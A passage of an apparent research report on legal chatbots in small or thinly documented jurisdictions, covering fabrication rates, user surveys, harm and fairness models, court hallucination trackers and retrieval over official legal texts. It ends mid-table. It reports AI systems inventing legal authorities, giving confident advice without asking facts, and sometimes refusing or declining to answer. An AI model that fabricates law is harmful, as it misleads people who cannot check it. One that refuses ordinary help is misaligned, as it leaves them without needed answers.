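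To turn a national test into a comparison, the organisation needs a partner in a better-documented country. For each local question, a lawyer in that country writes a question about the same kind of information, such as which article sets out who may become a conciliator or mediator. Both teams use the same prompts and marking rules, and lawyers in both countries check the judge's marking. Spain would be a good partner for Colombia because both tests could be in Spanish, which would rule out language as a cause of any difference in results.

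An organisation without a partner can still look for differences within its own country's law. It could label each question with the date the provision last changed and the number of published documents that discuss it. The Colombian results show why it needs both labels. Four of the hardest questions concerned a single 2022 statute, and models may have struggled with them because the statute was recent, because few texts discussed its individual articles, or because the questions required exact article numbers. Comparing that statute with an equally recent but more widely discussed one, using the same kinds of question, would help separate these explanations.

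## Judging who is harmed and whether flawed help is better than none

A model's fabrication rate doesn't measure how much harm its false answers cause. Two countries with the same rate can differ greatly in how many people lose a claim or a home because of those answers. The number depends on who asks, what they ask about, and whether they can find out some other way that the answer is false.

### Who asks chatbots about the law

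The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16%) had used an AI chatbot for help with it. JUSTICE reports that the share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to be male and employed.

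Only 6% of the chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users turned to 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34% against 45%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to an advice charity or helpline. The survey cannot show whether chatbots kept people away from solicitors or whether people who could not afford a solicitor turned to chatbots.

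Most of the problems in the shared conversations fall outside the scope of legal aid. People asked about their rights, but they also wanted the model to put letters into plain language, draft complaints, check their own solicitor's work, and reassure them. Thin coverage affects some of these uses more than others. A model can explain a pasted letter without knowing much local law, but it needs that knowledge to work out an appeal deadline.

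In the Czech Republic, the legal advice group Frank Bold let the public put questions to GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. In *LLMs & Legal Aid*, Kuk and Harasta (2025) analysed 3,847 queries from 1,252 people. About 65% asked for information about the law and 35% for advice on what to do. Only 30% described the facts of their situation, and the tool did not allow follow-up questions, so many people received answers that could not account for their circumstances. More than half of the users asked only one question.

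Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, found that 71% of 1,367 English-language chatbot conversations with legal content sought personal or practical guidance. This is higher than the Czech 35%, but the figures are not comparable, because the 71% includes requests for procedural steps and for drafts, and Frank Bold told its users that the tool could not draft documents. Immigration was the largest topic, at 14% of the conversations that sought guidance. Immigrants may be especially exposed to fabricated law, since many have to deal with an unfamiliar legal system in a second language.

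None of this research covers a very small jurisdiction, so a legal aid body in Malta or Barbados would have to ask its own clients. If the British sample was spread across the UK in proportion to population, only six or seven of the 233 chatbot users lived in Northern Ireland.

### What a false answer can cost

Self-represented litigants have no lawyer to catch a false answer before they act on it. Mistakes about time limits carry some of the worst risks, because courts often cannot revive a claim brought too late. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) report that people who took advice from unlicensed human advisers have missed deadlines for legal residency in the United States and been deported. A chatbot that caused someone to miss the same deadline would do the same damage. Clients can sue a negligent lawyer for malpractice,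 but those claims generally depend on a lawyer-client relationship, which a chatbot's user does not have.

People can also lose money. In countries where the loser pays the winner's legal costs, a person who sues because of a rule that does not exist can end up owing more than the claim was worth.

Courts have so far been fairly lenient with many self-represented people who cited invented cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. Of 28 entries about self-represented litigants from late April 2026, 18 record a warning or admonishment and none records a fine or costs order. But an appeals court in Iowa treated a litigant's arguments as waived because no valid authority supported them, and a federal court in Arizona struck out a motion. In 2023, according to an older entry, a court in Maine dismissed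 a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees as a sanction.

The largest study of outcomes, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), covers American federal courts. It found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 11% of civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 17% afterwards. To identify complaints that people had probably drafted with AI, Cohen-Sasson looked for sentences of even length, a varied vocabulary and words typical of AI text. In civil rights and similar cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61% of the 406 flagged complaints and 54% of the 1,911 others, even though the flagged complaints contained more legal citations.

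This does not prove that AI made anyone's case worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to use a chatbot because no lawyer will take them on, and the style measure also flags some complaints that people wrote unaided. Plaintiffs won three of 47 cases in the flagged group and 28 of 333 in the other, but too few cases reached judgment to compare success rates.

### From unequal errors to unequal harm

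An error does harm only if the user fails to notice it. Suppose a model fabricates law in a share F of its answers and users catch a share d of the fabrications. The number of unnoticed fabrications per 1,000 questions is

$$1000 \times F \times (1-d)$$

The figures below are invented. Place A has free online statutes and plenty of advice centres, and place B has neither.

| | Place A | Place B | B compared with A |
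|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | 5% | 40% | 8 times |
| Fabrications that users catch | 60% | 20% | – |
| Fabrications that users miss | 40% | 80% | 2 times |
| Unnoticed fabrications per 1,000 questions | 20 | 320 | 16 times |

The fabrication rate is eight times as high in B as in A, but people in B go on believing sixteen times as many false answers, so a report that gave only the fabrication rates would understate the gap. If all the other answers are correct and users accept them, about 2% of the answers that people in A still believe after checking are false (20 of 970), compared with 35% in B (320 of 920).

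The gap widens only if people in B catch a smaller share of errors than people in A. If people in B had learned to distrust chatbots and caught 80% of fabrications, they would miss 80 per 1,000 questions, four times as many as in A.

Errors are probably caught less often in B. Liu and colleagues cite American courts' observations that self-represented litigants lack commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. Escher and colleagues note that laypeople often either do not verify what a chatbot tells them or check it by asking another chatbot. A second chatbot is a poor check on thinly covered law, because all three models in Alrajeh's test fabricated a large share of their answers about the Saudi statute.

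No published study appears to measure how often users in different places notice false legal answers. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by giving laypeople in each place the same mix of true and false answers about their own law, letting them check the answers for half an hour with whatever they normally use, and counting the false ones they still believed.

### Three standards of fairness

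People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether a product is fair. Some think a model should be equally accurate everywhere, others that it should reach a minimum accuracy in each place, and others that it only has to leave people better off than they are now.

The invented example below compares three products. Without AI, 70% of people in A and 40% of people in B would find the correct answer to a legal question. The minimum is 60%.

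| | Correct in A | Correct in B | Equally accurate? | Meets the minimum? | Better than now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 95% | 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product 2 | 55% | 55% | Yes | No | Only in B |
| Product 3 | 95% | 45% | No | No | Yes |

Equal accuracy is appealing when everyone pays the same price, or when one government offers the same chatbot to all its regions. The usual objection is that a developer can achieve it by making the product worse for A, as Product 2 shows, which philosophers call levelling down. Equal accuracy would not produce equal harm either. If people in B miss twice the share of errors that people in A miss, the fabrication rate in B would have to be half the rate in A for the same number of false answers to go unnoticed.

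A minimum standard is like the licensing of lawyers, who must show basic competence to practise but need not be equally good. Such a standard protects people in B without holding back improvements in A. But someone has to choose the threshold and decide what happens when a product falls below it. If the provider of Product 3 withdrew it from B, people there would lose its correct answers as well as its false ones.

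Only the third standard compares the product with people's real alternatives. Its weakness is that it is easiest for a provider to meet where people are worst served. Product 3 passes although most people in B still get no correct answer, and it would still pass if the gap between the places grew every year.

Different standards suit different decisions. A legal aid body deciding whether to offer a chatbot mainly needs to know whether its clients would be better off with it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product onto the market has more reason to set a minimum level of accuracy. A developer that charges the same price everywhere should at least publish how much its product's accuracy varies between legal systems.

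### The case for imperfect help

Suppose a landlord on a small island has kept a tenant's deposit. The few local lawyers charge more than the deposit is worth, and one of them already acts for the landlord. The tenancy act is not online. The tenant will probably give up without a chatbot, but with its help can write a clear letter asking for the money back, collect the right photographs and receipts, and learn that a tribunal might hear the claim. If the landlord pays after the letter, a wrong section number in it has done no harm.

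On this argument, imperfect help may be most valuable in the places with the highest fabrication rates, because people there have so little else. The argument does not require that chatbots help people win cases. Cohen-Sasson points out that being heard has value in itself, and that a person whose claim fails is in a different position from one who could never reach a court. In the American data, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others, so serial litigants do not explain the pattern.

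More filings can also mean more successes, even if each one is less likely to succeed. Self-represented plaintiffs went from bringing an average of 4,152 federal civil cases a quarter to 6,423. If the share that succeeded had fallen from 5% to 4%, the number of successes would still have risen from about 208 to 257 a quarter.

Supporters add that restrictions on legal advice protect lawyers as well as the public. Escher and colleagues favour enforcing these restrictions, but they acknowledge earlier research which found that lawyers file more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious consumer injuries in a year. A chatbot that refuses to discuss deadlines also harms people who then miss them, which is why Taranukhin and Shwartz count a blanket refusal as a failure.

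### The reply

The tenant on the island is also the person least able to discover that the chatbot is wrong. If it gives the time limit for a claim as six months when it is really 30 days, the tenant has no free copy of the statute, advice centre or affordable lawyer to check with. This lack of other sources makes a correct answer valuable, but it also makes a false one more likely to go uncorrected.

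Escher and colleagues turned 65 American court cases about unlicensed legal practice into three-turn conversations on immigration, foreclosure, bankruptcy, family law and personal injury, and ran them through 23 models. Another model classified 58% of the 26,910 responses as legal advice of the kind that courts reserve for lawyers. Newer models gave such advice more often. They also seemed less likely to tell users to see a lawyer, though chance could explain that trend (p = 0.077). A referral is of little use where no lawyer is available.

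These percentages show how readily the models gave advice, not how often they were wrong. To assess quality, the team asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each. The lawyers objected more to the chatbots' failure to ask questions than to invented authorities. When asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots recommended steps such as filing for bankruptcy without finding out whether the owner could afford to keep the house. On immigration questions, chatbots listed too few documents, which could lead officials to reject an application.

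Escher and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to assert that chatbots are better than nothing, but their evidence does not show that chatbots are worse than nothing. The lawyers, who have an interest in the answer, judged the conversations against good professional practice, and nobody followed real users to see what happened to them.

One of their results complicates the advice to name the jurisdiction in the question. When the prompt included the user's location, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often, with a median increase of 4.4 percentage points. All the locations were American. If the same happens elsewhere, a user in a small country who names it may get the right country's law more often, but also more confident advice about law the model has learned little about.

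How laypeople phrase their questions may add to the errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who lack legal vocabulary will describe their problems ambiguously or start from popular misconceptions, which the model may accept and build on. This is plausible, given how models handle false premises, but the argument is not based on measurements of real users.

### How bad must a false answer be?

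The two sides disagree partly about a quantity that one can calculate. Count each correct answer as a gain of one unit and each unnoticed false answer as a loss of c units. A chatbot does more good than harm if

$$\text{extra correct answers} > c \times \text{extra unnoticed false answers}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 questions in places A and B. "Extra" means compared with what people would have had without the chatbot. The last column gives the value of c at which benefit and harm are equal.

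| Place and alternative | Extra correct answers | Extra unnoticed false answers | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no other help | 950 | 20 | 47.5 |
| B, no other help | 600 | 320 | 1.9 |
| B, other help gives 400 correct and 100 false answers | 200 | 220 | 0.9 |

In A, the chatbot is worth having unless a false answer does nearly 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good. In B, the limit is about two. It falls below one if people in B could otherwise have asked relatives, a helpline or a search engine, and the chatbot then leaves them worse off even if a false answer does only as much harm as a correct one does good. Comparing the chatbot with no help at all is often wrong, because almost every chatbot user in the British survey had some other source of help. But the last row assumes that people use the chatbot instead of that help. If they use both, as most of the British users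 did, the helpline may catch some of the false answers.

The value of c also varies with the question. It is probably well below one for the wording of a complaint, because the user can write again, but it may be far above two for the time limit on an appeal or the choice of an immigration form. An organisation in a place like B could therefore reasonably offer a chatbot for explaining and drafting letters but not for closed-book questions about deadlines.

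### Dependence on free models

People who cannot afford a lawyer may not want to pay for a chatbot, and a subscription that costs the same everywhere takes a larger share of income in a poorer country. Free users often get a smaller or older model. In July 2026, Anthropic's default free model was Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, while its top paid model was Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. An older model is more likely to have missed a recent amendment, and smaller models invented more scholarly references in the research described earlier.

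However, a paid model is not necessarily safer, because it may give legal advice more often. In the audit by Escher and colleagues, Fable 5's rate of giving legal advice was 36 points higher than Haiku 4.5's. The team links this to a change in Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which in 2023 included avoiding the appearance of giving specific legal advice and in 2026 compared Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. The extra advice benefits users if the paid model also knows more law, but if it knows a small country's law little better, they may get more false answers. The audit did not measure accuracy, so a tester should run the same local questions on both models and report fabrications and correct answers for each.

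### Flattening legal variety

Answers that apply the wrong country's law could affect more than the individual user. If millions of people draft contracts, complaints and letters with models that handle a few legal systems best, the law people follow in practice could drift towards those systems.

Model errors could displace local law in a place like Jersey, an island of about 100,000 people. Its contract law has roots in Norman customary law. A binding contract there needs a *cause*, roughly a reason for the obligation, whereas English law requires consideration, something given in return for a promise. A Jersey shopkeeper who consults a model trained mostly on English and American text could easily get the answer that a promise is unenforceable for lack of consideration. If the supplier gets the same answer from another chatbot and both people believe it, they will settle as if English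 law applied, and no court will correct them. Their letters may then end up in the training data for later models.

Decision-makers can also adopt false law before anyone objects. Charlotin's database includes a Québec arbitration award that a court annulled because it relied on non-existent authorities, and a Georgia trial court order that the state's Supreme Court vacated. The authorities in these cases were invented, not foreign, so the cases are not examples of flattening. But in a small system, a single uncorrected ruling based on false law may be the only precedent on its point.

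There is little evidence of flattening itself. Wang and Suresh found that models often assume American rules when they must give one answer, but not that anyone's legal practice has changed. Small jurisdictions have also long borrowed law, often usefully, and their courts may look to English or French decisions when they have none of their own. The worry is unannounced borrowing. Researchers could test for it by comparing how often filings in a small jurisdiction cite foreign law, or use terms that local law does not recognise, before and after 2022. They would need to count filings by lawyers and by self-represented litigants separately.

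### Counting court incidents

Charlotin's database is the best-known record of fabricated law in courts. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 cases in November 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to legal data, counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 listed in October, or 68%. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American cases. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases worldwide also involve people without lawyers.

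A fabricated citation reaches the database only if someone files it, a judge or opponent notices it, the court discusses it in a decision that outsiders can obtain, and Charlotin learns of it. Charlotin told Robert that the database's coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court information is more accessible. The high American count therefore may not mean that fabrication is mainly an American problem, which would be the opposite of what thin documentation would predict.

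The invented figures below follow fabricated citations through these stages.

| Stage | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 50,000 | 500 |
| Filings with fabricated law | 1,000 (2%) | 50 (10%) |
| Judge or opponent notices | 500 (50%) | 15 (30%) |
| Available decision discusses it | 300 (60%) | 3 (20%) |
| Database includes the decision | 270 (90%) | 1 or 2 (50%) |

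The small country's fabrication rate is five times the large country's, but it has only one or two entries, compared with 270 for the large country. Dividing by the number of AI-assisted filings would still wrongly rank the large country as worse, with 5.4 entries per 1,000 filings compared with about three for the small country.

Trackers of this kind also depend on individuals. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes Charlotin saying that the upkeep had begun to feel "a bit too much". The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm from all kinds of AI, warned that a cluster of reports from Kosovo in one of its roundups reflected what its editors had collected rather than how often harm occurred there.

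By October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of UK AI hallucination cases had 100 entries, including suspected and disputed ones. About 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) cautions that the figures do not show how error rates compare between groups. He also thinks the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower courts' decisions are never published, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

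Charlotin is less worried, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI tools. Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but only 117 of its cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will probably keep rising for some time. The count is also a poor measure of wrong authorities, which were far more common than invented ones in the Colombian test and are harder for a busy court to spot.

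Courts in some small jurisdictions have addressed the use of AI in litigation. In the Cayman Islands, the Grand Court commented on AI tools in a January 2025 judgment, *Bradley v Frye-Chaikin*. Walkers' *The use of AI tools in Cayman Islands legal proceedings* (2025) concludes from it that anyone who uses such tools is personally responsible for the accuracy of what they put before the court. In a later Cayman appeal, a self-represented man relied on two cases that the judges could not trace, one supposedly Jamaican and the other supposedly a 2012 decision of the court hearing the appeal, according to the Cayman Compass. Collas Crill's *AI and the courts* (2026) reports that courts in Jersey and Guernsey ruled in 2026 that people without lawyers must also make sure that their authorities are genuine and support the argument. According to the lawyer Antony Holden, New Zealand's Supreme Court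 dealt with apparently hallucinated cases from a self-represented litigant in the first judgment of its 2026 series.

These rulings show that fabricated citations have reached small courts, but not how common they are there. Even a count per head of population would mislead. The Cayman Islands, Jersey and Guernsey are financial centres whose courts hear many disputes for their size, and commercial law firms there write about notable judgments to attract clients. A country of the same size without such firms might have just as many fabricated citations but no public trace of them.

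A court that wants to know how often its filings contain fabricated law should therefore check a random sample rather than wait for incidents. It could draw 200 recent filings and have a clerk look up every authority in them, whether or not anyone had objected. If ten contained fabricated law, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

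## Supplying the model with official legal texts

Giving a model the text of the law should help most where the model has learned least. Hariri and Ho's results for American states fit this, since retrieval tended to help more in less populous states. But the answers then depend on the collection of legal texts, and a small country's collection may have gaps.

### From the statute book to the answer

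The builder of a legal retrieval system collects the texts, divides them into passages and indexes them. The system then searches the index for each question, and the model answers with citations. Each of these steps can fail when the law is thinly documented.

Official texts are difficult to collect when they exist only on paper or as images. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (2026) describes a system for African countries where French is an administrative language, and notes that legal documents there are typically scans of mixed quality. If character-recognition software misreads a 30-day time limit as 80 days, the model will cite a real article but repeat the wrong time limit.

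The next step is to divide the texts into passages. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) cut the European Union's GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code into overlapping passages of 600 tokens and gave models the ten best matches for each question. The Luxembourg code has shorter articles, so a passage often contained several unrelated rules. Only 24% to 35% of the passages retrieved from the code were relevant, compared with 54% to 77% for the GDPR.

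Cutting the text at article boundaries avoids this problem but can separate a rule from a definition or exception elsewhere in the law. STARA, the statute search tool described earlier, adds definitions, cross-references and the headings above each provision to the passage. On the unemployment insurance questions, Afane and colleagues found it at least 13 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary retrieval system from earlier tests. The systems used different models, so the extra context may not explain the whole difference.

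Search software works in two main ways. Keyword search looks for the words of the question and gives rare words more weight. In BM25, a widely used method, the weight of a word that appears in n of N passages is

$$\ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

If a collection has 1,000 passages, a word found in 10 of them has a weight of 4.5 and a word found in 300 has a weight of 0.8. The other method, embedding search, uses a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It can match "kicked out of my flat" with "eviction", but it may work badly in a language with little text to train the embedding model on. Keyword search doesn't have this weakness, although it can miss matches in languages such as Estonian and Icelandic, where nouns take many forms.

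For the GDPR, passages found by keyword search contained 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, while those found by an embedding model called E5 contained about 66%. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested 532 questions on Canadian case law and also found that retrieval results depended on design choices. A builder should therefore compare both kinds of search on local questions before choosing one.

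The model can still answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the right passage. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that the model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about the special rule in the prompt, and may follow the general one. This error is especially likely for a small country whose law differs from a large neighbour's. Citations can also be unreliable, because a system may write a statement first and look for a source afterwards.

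The invented figures below show how these failures add up. Each percentage applies to the questions that passed the previous step.

| Step | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| The collection contains the provision | 99% | 70% |
| The text is the version in force | 98% | 85% |
| The search finds it | 90% | 80% |
| The model reports and cites it correctly | 95% | 95% |
| All four steps succeed | 83% | 45% |

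The model handles the texts equally well for both countries. A perfect model would raise the small country's result only from 45% to 48%, while a collection of texts as complete as the large country's would raise it to 64%.

### Getting hold of the texts

In many sub-Saharan countries, neither the government nor parliament puts legislation online, according to mySociety's *The state of African Legal Information Institutes*, and some court decisions exist only on paper in closed storage. Commercial databases are often too expensive to use instead. *Legal Research without Barriers* reports that Nigerian law students and law libraries often cannot afford the local subscription services.

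Free databases called legal information institutes publish many of the available legal texts. CanLII covers Canada, BAILII Britain and Ireland, and PacLII the Pacific islands. AfricanLII's *African Law Compendiums* page describes a service that the University of Cape Town and the organisation Laws.Africa run together to search open national collections. AfricanLII's *LIIs in Africa Impact Report* (2022) reports that the African institutes had three million users in 2020, 60% of whom had no access to a commercial alternative. It also lists making more scanned documents searchable as a priority, so a search tool may miss some texts that are online.

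Legal databases that are open to readers may still restrict their use in AI systems. The Australasian Legal Information Institute (AustLII) prohibits AI uses of the documents on its own site and its New Zealand counterpart, including retrieving a document to answer a question. CanLII holds more than three million documents, but its terms prohibit bulk and automated access. The *Terms of Use* of LawLibrary, a free South African database, prohibit making too many requests. The *Terms of Use* of the Pan-African Parliament's PAP Open Data Portal are more permissive. They allow anyone to reuse its legal texts for non-commercial purposes with credit, which would suit a legal aid charity but not a company selling subscriptions.

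These restrictions can protect people named in judgments and keep automated requests from overwhelming small databases. They also mean that a country's law can be free to read online but unavailable to chatbots. Permission from one institute does not cover another, so a builder who wants to use both PacLII and BAILII needs to check each one's terms. For statutes, the government that issues them may be able to supply the files directly. Some institutes are also adding AI to their own services. CanLII launched an enhanced search service, Search+, in early 2026, according to *Beyond Search*, an article by Lexum, which supplies CanLII's technology.

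Small legal systems have the advantage that a complete collection of their laws may be short enough for people to check. *An Senegalese Legal Texts Structuration Using LLM-augmented Knowledge Graph* (2025) reports extracting 7,967 articles of Senegalese law as groundwork for a legal assistant. If comparing each article with the official text took two minutes, one person could check them all in about 266 hours, or roughly seven weeks of work.

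### Recording rank, dates and language

Even correct legal texts can conflict, so a model needs more than the texts themselves. Magesh and colleagues found that all the systems they tested had trouble with the ranking of legal authorities. One, for example, wrote that the Supreme Court of Nebraska had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. A collection of legal texts should therefore record who issued each text, its type and, for a regulation, the act that authorises it. The system can then at least warn the user if, for example, a ministry's notice sets a fee above the maximum in the act.

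Each provision also needs the dates on which it came into force and stopped applying. Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, once presented a Californian decision as good law and cited the case that had overruled it as support. Old texts are still needed, because courts often apply the law in force when the events happened. In Germany, a tenant's objection to an eviction had to be in writing with a signature until 1 January 2025, when an email became enough. An objection emailed in December 2024 therefore did not meet the formal requirements.

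Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, built a system that handles such changes. It reads the date of the events from the question and removes every version of the law that was not in force on that date before searching. When they tested it without the date filter on some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially. The system needs dated versions of each statute, and Germany has no official machine-readable database of these, so the team used a private website. A small country may have no such website, and someone would have to reconstruct the older versions from its gazettes.

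A collection in several languages must also record which version is authoritative. Under Malta's constitution, the Maltese text of a law prevails if it conflicts with the English one. In Switzerland, the German, French and Italian texts of federal laws are equally binding, while the English translations have no legal force. A system that searches only in English could give a Maltese user an answer that matches the English text but conflicts with the binding Maltese one. A system could instead search in the user's language and show the authoritative article beside the answer.

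### Errors in well-stocked commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known early test of retrieval in law. In spring 2024, they put 202 questions about American law to three commercial products and to GPT-4, which answered without access to legal sources. They preregistered the questions so that they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. Legal experts marked an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims.

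Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, all less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI searched only a library of practice guides, and it answered 62% of the questions incompletely, often declining to answer at all. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained hallucinations. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Ask Practical Law AI nor Westlaw's tool was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

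The products needed different fixes because their hallucinations tended to have different causes. Poor search results contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them from the documents each product displayed.

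The questions were deliberately difficult and the products have since changed, so these rates don't apply to current tools. The test is still relevant to small countries. The companies behind these products own some of the largest legal databases in the world, so thin coverage cannot explain most of the errors. A system for Malta or Barbados could make the same errors even with a complete collection of local legal texts.

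Later results for commercial tools were also poor. On Afane and colleagues' unemployment insurance questions, Lexis+ AI identified only 29% of the cases in which a state had the rule. Westlaw's tool identified 91%, but it also reported a rule in 596 cases where the answer key recorded none. Some of those answers may have been right, because the key had omissions. Telling a user that no rule exists when one does can do as much harm as inventing a rule.

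### The GDPR and the law of Luxembourg

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) is the closest available comparison of retrieval for a famous law and for the law of a small country. The study tested eight systems, pairing keyword search and E5 embedding search with each of four models. Each system answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and a legal expert checked them.

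Software split each answer into factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported it. Another legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, half on each law, and the team tested six of the systems on them. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained at least one hallucinated claim.

| Search and model | GDPR | Luxembourg code | GDPR, expert's questions | Luxembourg code, expert's questions |
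|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Keyword, Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 41% | – | – |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 31% | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 20% | 8% | 23% | 34% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 32% | 25% | 34% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 21% | 14% | – | – |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36% | 22% | 18% | 25% |

Even when they could search the right law, most of these systems made an unsupported claim in at least one in seven answers. Those answers usually contained only one unsupported claim, which makes the error easy to overlook.

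The systems did not consistently do worse on the small country's law. Six of the eight did better on the Luxembourg code than on the GDPR with the original questions. Four of the six did worse on it with the expert's questions, where the rates averaged 25% for Luxembourg and 22% for the GDPR. In Alrajeh's closed-book test, however, models fabricated far more of their answers about the Saudi law than about the GDPR. The studies used different models and measures, but one would expect this contrast if supplying the text removes most of the effect of thin coverage.

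The two worst results for Luxembourg, from Llama and Mixtral with keyword search, probably have more to do with the search than with the law. The passages supplied to these two models contained about 65% of the points in the reference answers, while those supplied to GPT-4 and GPT-5 contained about 91%. The same search program should return the same passages for every model, so something else must have differed between the runs. Without those two systems, an average of 4.9% of the claims about Luxembourg law were hallucinated, compared with 4.5% of those about the GDPR.

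The test was easier than real use in several ways. Each system searched only the correct law, so it could not retrieve a Belgian statute by mistake. Luxembourg's code descends from Napoleon's, so the models' training data probably included a great deal about closely related law. An answer that accurately repeated an irrelevant passage did not count as a hallucination. The study also did not test the models without retrieval, so it can't show how many errors retrieval prevented.

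The results on the expert's questions are a reason not to rely on machine-written ones. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate for Luxembourg on the original questions, at 8%, but its rate on the expert's questions was 34%. False premises were a particular weakness. One question asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. On the expert's false-premise questions, the same system made unsupported claims in about 31% of its answers on each law.

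Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims that contradict the evidence, but their software was bad at detecting contradictions. In a check against an expert's labels, only one of the about 38 GDPR claims it flagged as contradictions really was one, and it missed six others. A regulator who wants to know how often a system contradicts the law will still need lawyers to read the answers.

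### What happens when the search is perfect

The Japanese bar exam study shows what can go wrong after the search step. In one condition, a legally trained team member selected the relevant statutes by hand and put their full text in the prompt, along with example answers. The table compares this condition with prompts that contained only the examples.

| Model | False citations, examples only | False citations, examples and statutes | Average score, examples only | Average score, examples and statutes |
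|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30.8% | 22.8% | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.6% | 5.1% | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 10.2% | 16.8 | 17.6 |

Only Claude 3 Opus improved greatly on both measures. Even when given the statutes, o3 made about six false citations per essay. Some of these were probably citations of court decisions, which the team did not supply and which the models misstated far more often than statutes. Supplying only legislation would leave the same problem in any country where answers depend on case law.

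The examiners' comments suggest why the scores rose so little. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, complaints about missing or incorrect statutes fell from 34% of the commented answers to 17%. Complaints that an answer applied the law poorly to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%. The models tested are older, and newer ones may make better use of the same texts.

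### Retrieval or further training?

A developer can also fine-tune a model by training it further on a country's law. Yang and colleagues tested both retrieval and fine-tuning on their questions about Chinese, Californian and German law. Retrieval sometimes helped models choose the right conclusion, but it brought limited gains on a measure that credits citations only when the conclusion is also right. Fine-tuning substantially raised small models' scores on that measure, and some of these models cited the law better than much larger commercial models.

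However, the design of the comparison favoured fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues wrote seven sets of facts for each of 55 legal issues and used 70% of the material for training. They kept all questions about one set of facts together, but the same issue could appear in both the training and test material. A model could therefore learn which German articles govern contracts with minors from one story about a teenager and cite them again for another. The gain does not show that the model would cite the rest of German law any better, which researchers could test by holding back entire issues from training.

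Some of the gain from fine-tuning could also come from learning the citation format that the scoring software expects, as happened in Mahadi and colleagues' work on Bangladeshi law. Fine-tuning has two further drawbacks for a small country. It needs many lawyer-checked questions, and an amendment can make the learned answers wrong until someone retrains the model. With retrieval, the operator only has to replace the amended text. A sensible compromise may be to train a model to read and cite supplied provisions carefully, while keeping the rules in the retrieval collection.

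### Does ordinary web search close the gap?

Many chatbots can now search the web, which costs a legal aid body nothing to set up. Prior and colleagues compared web search with their dated collection on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. Some questions concerned amendments made after the models' training data ended, and others concerned past events to which an older version of the statute applied. An AI judge marked the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

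The table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct conclusion, excluding questions that required several provisions. Ranges span the results from two ways of searching the dated collection.

| Model and type of question | Closed-book | Web search | Dated collection |
|---|---|---|---|
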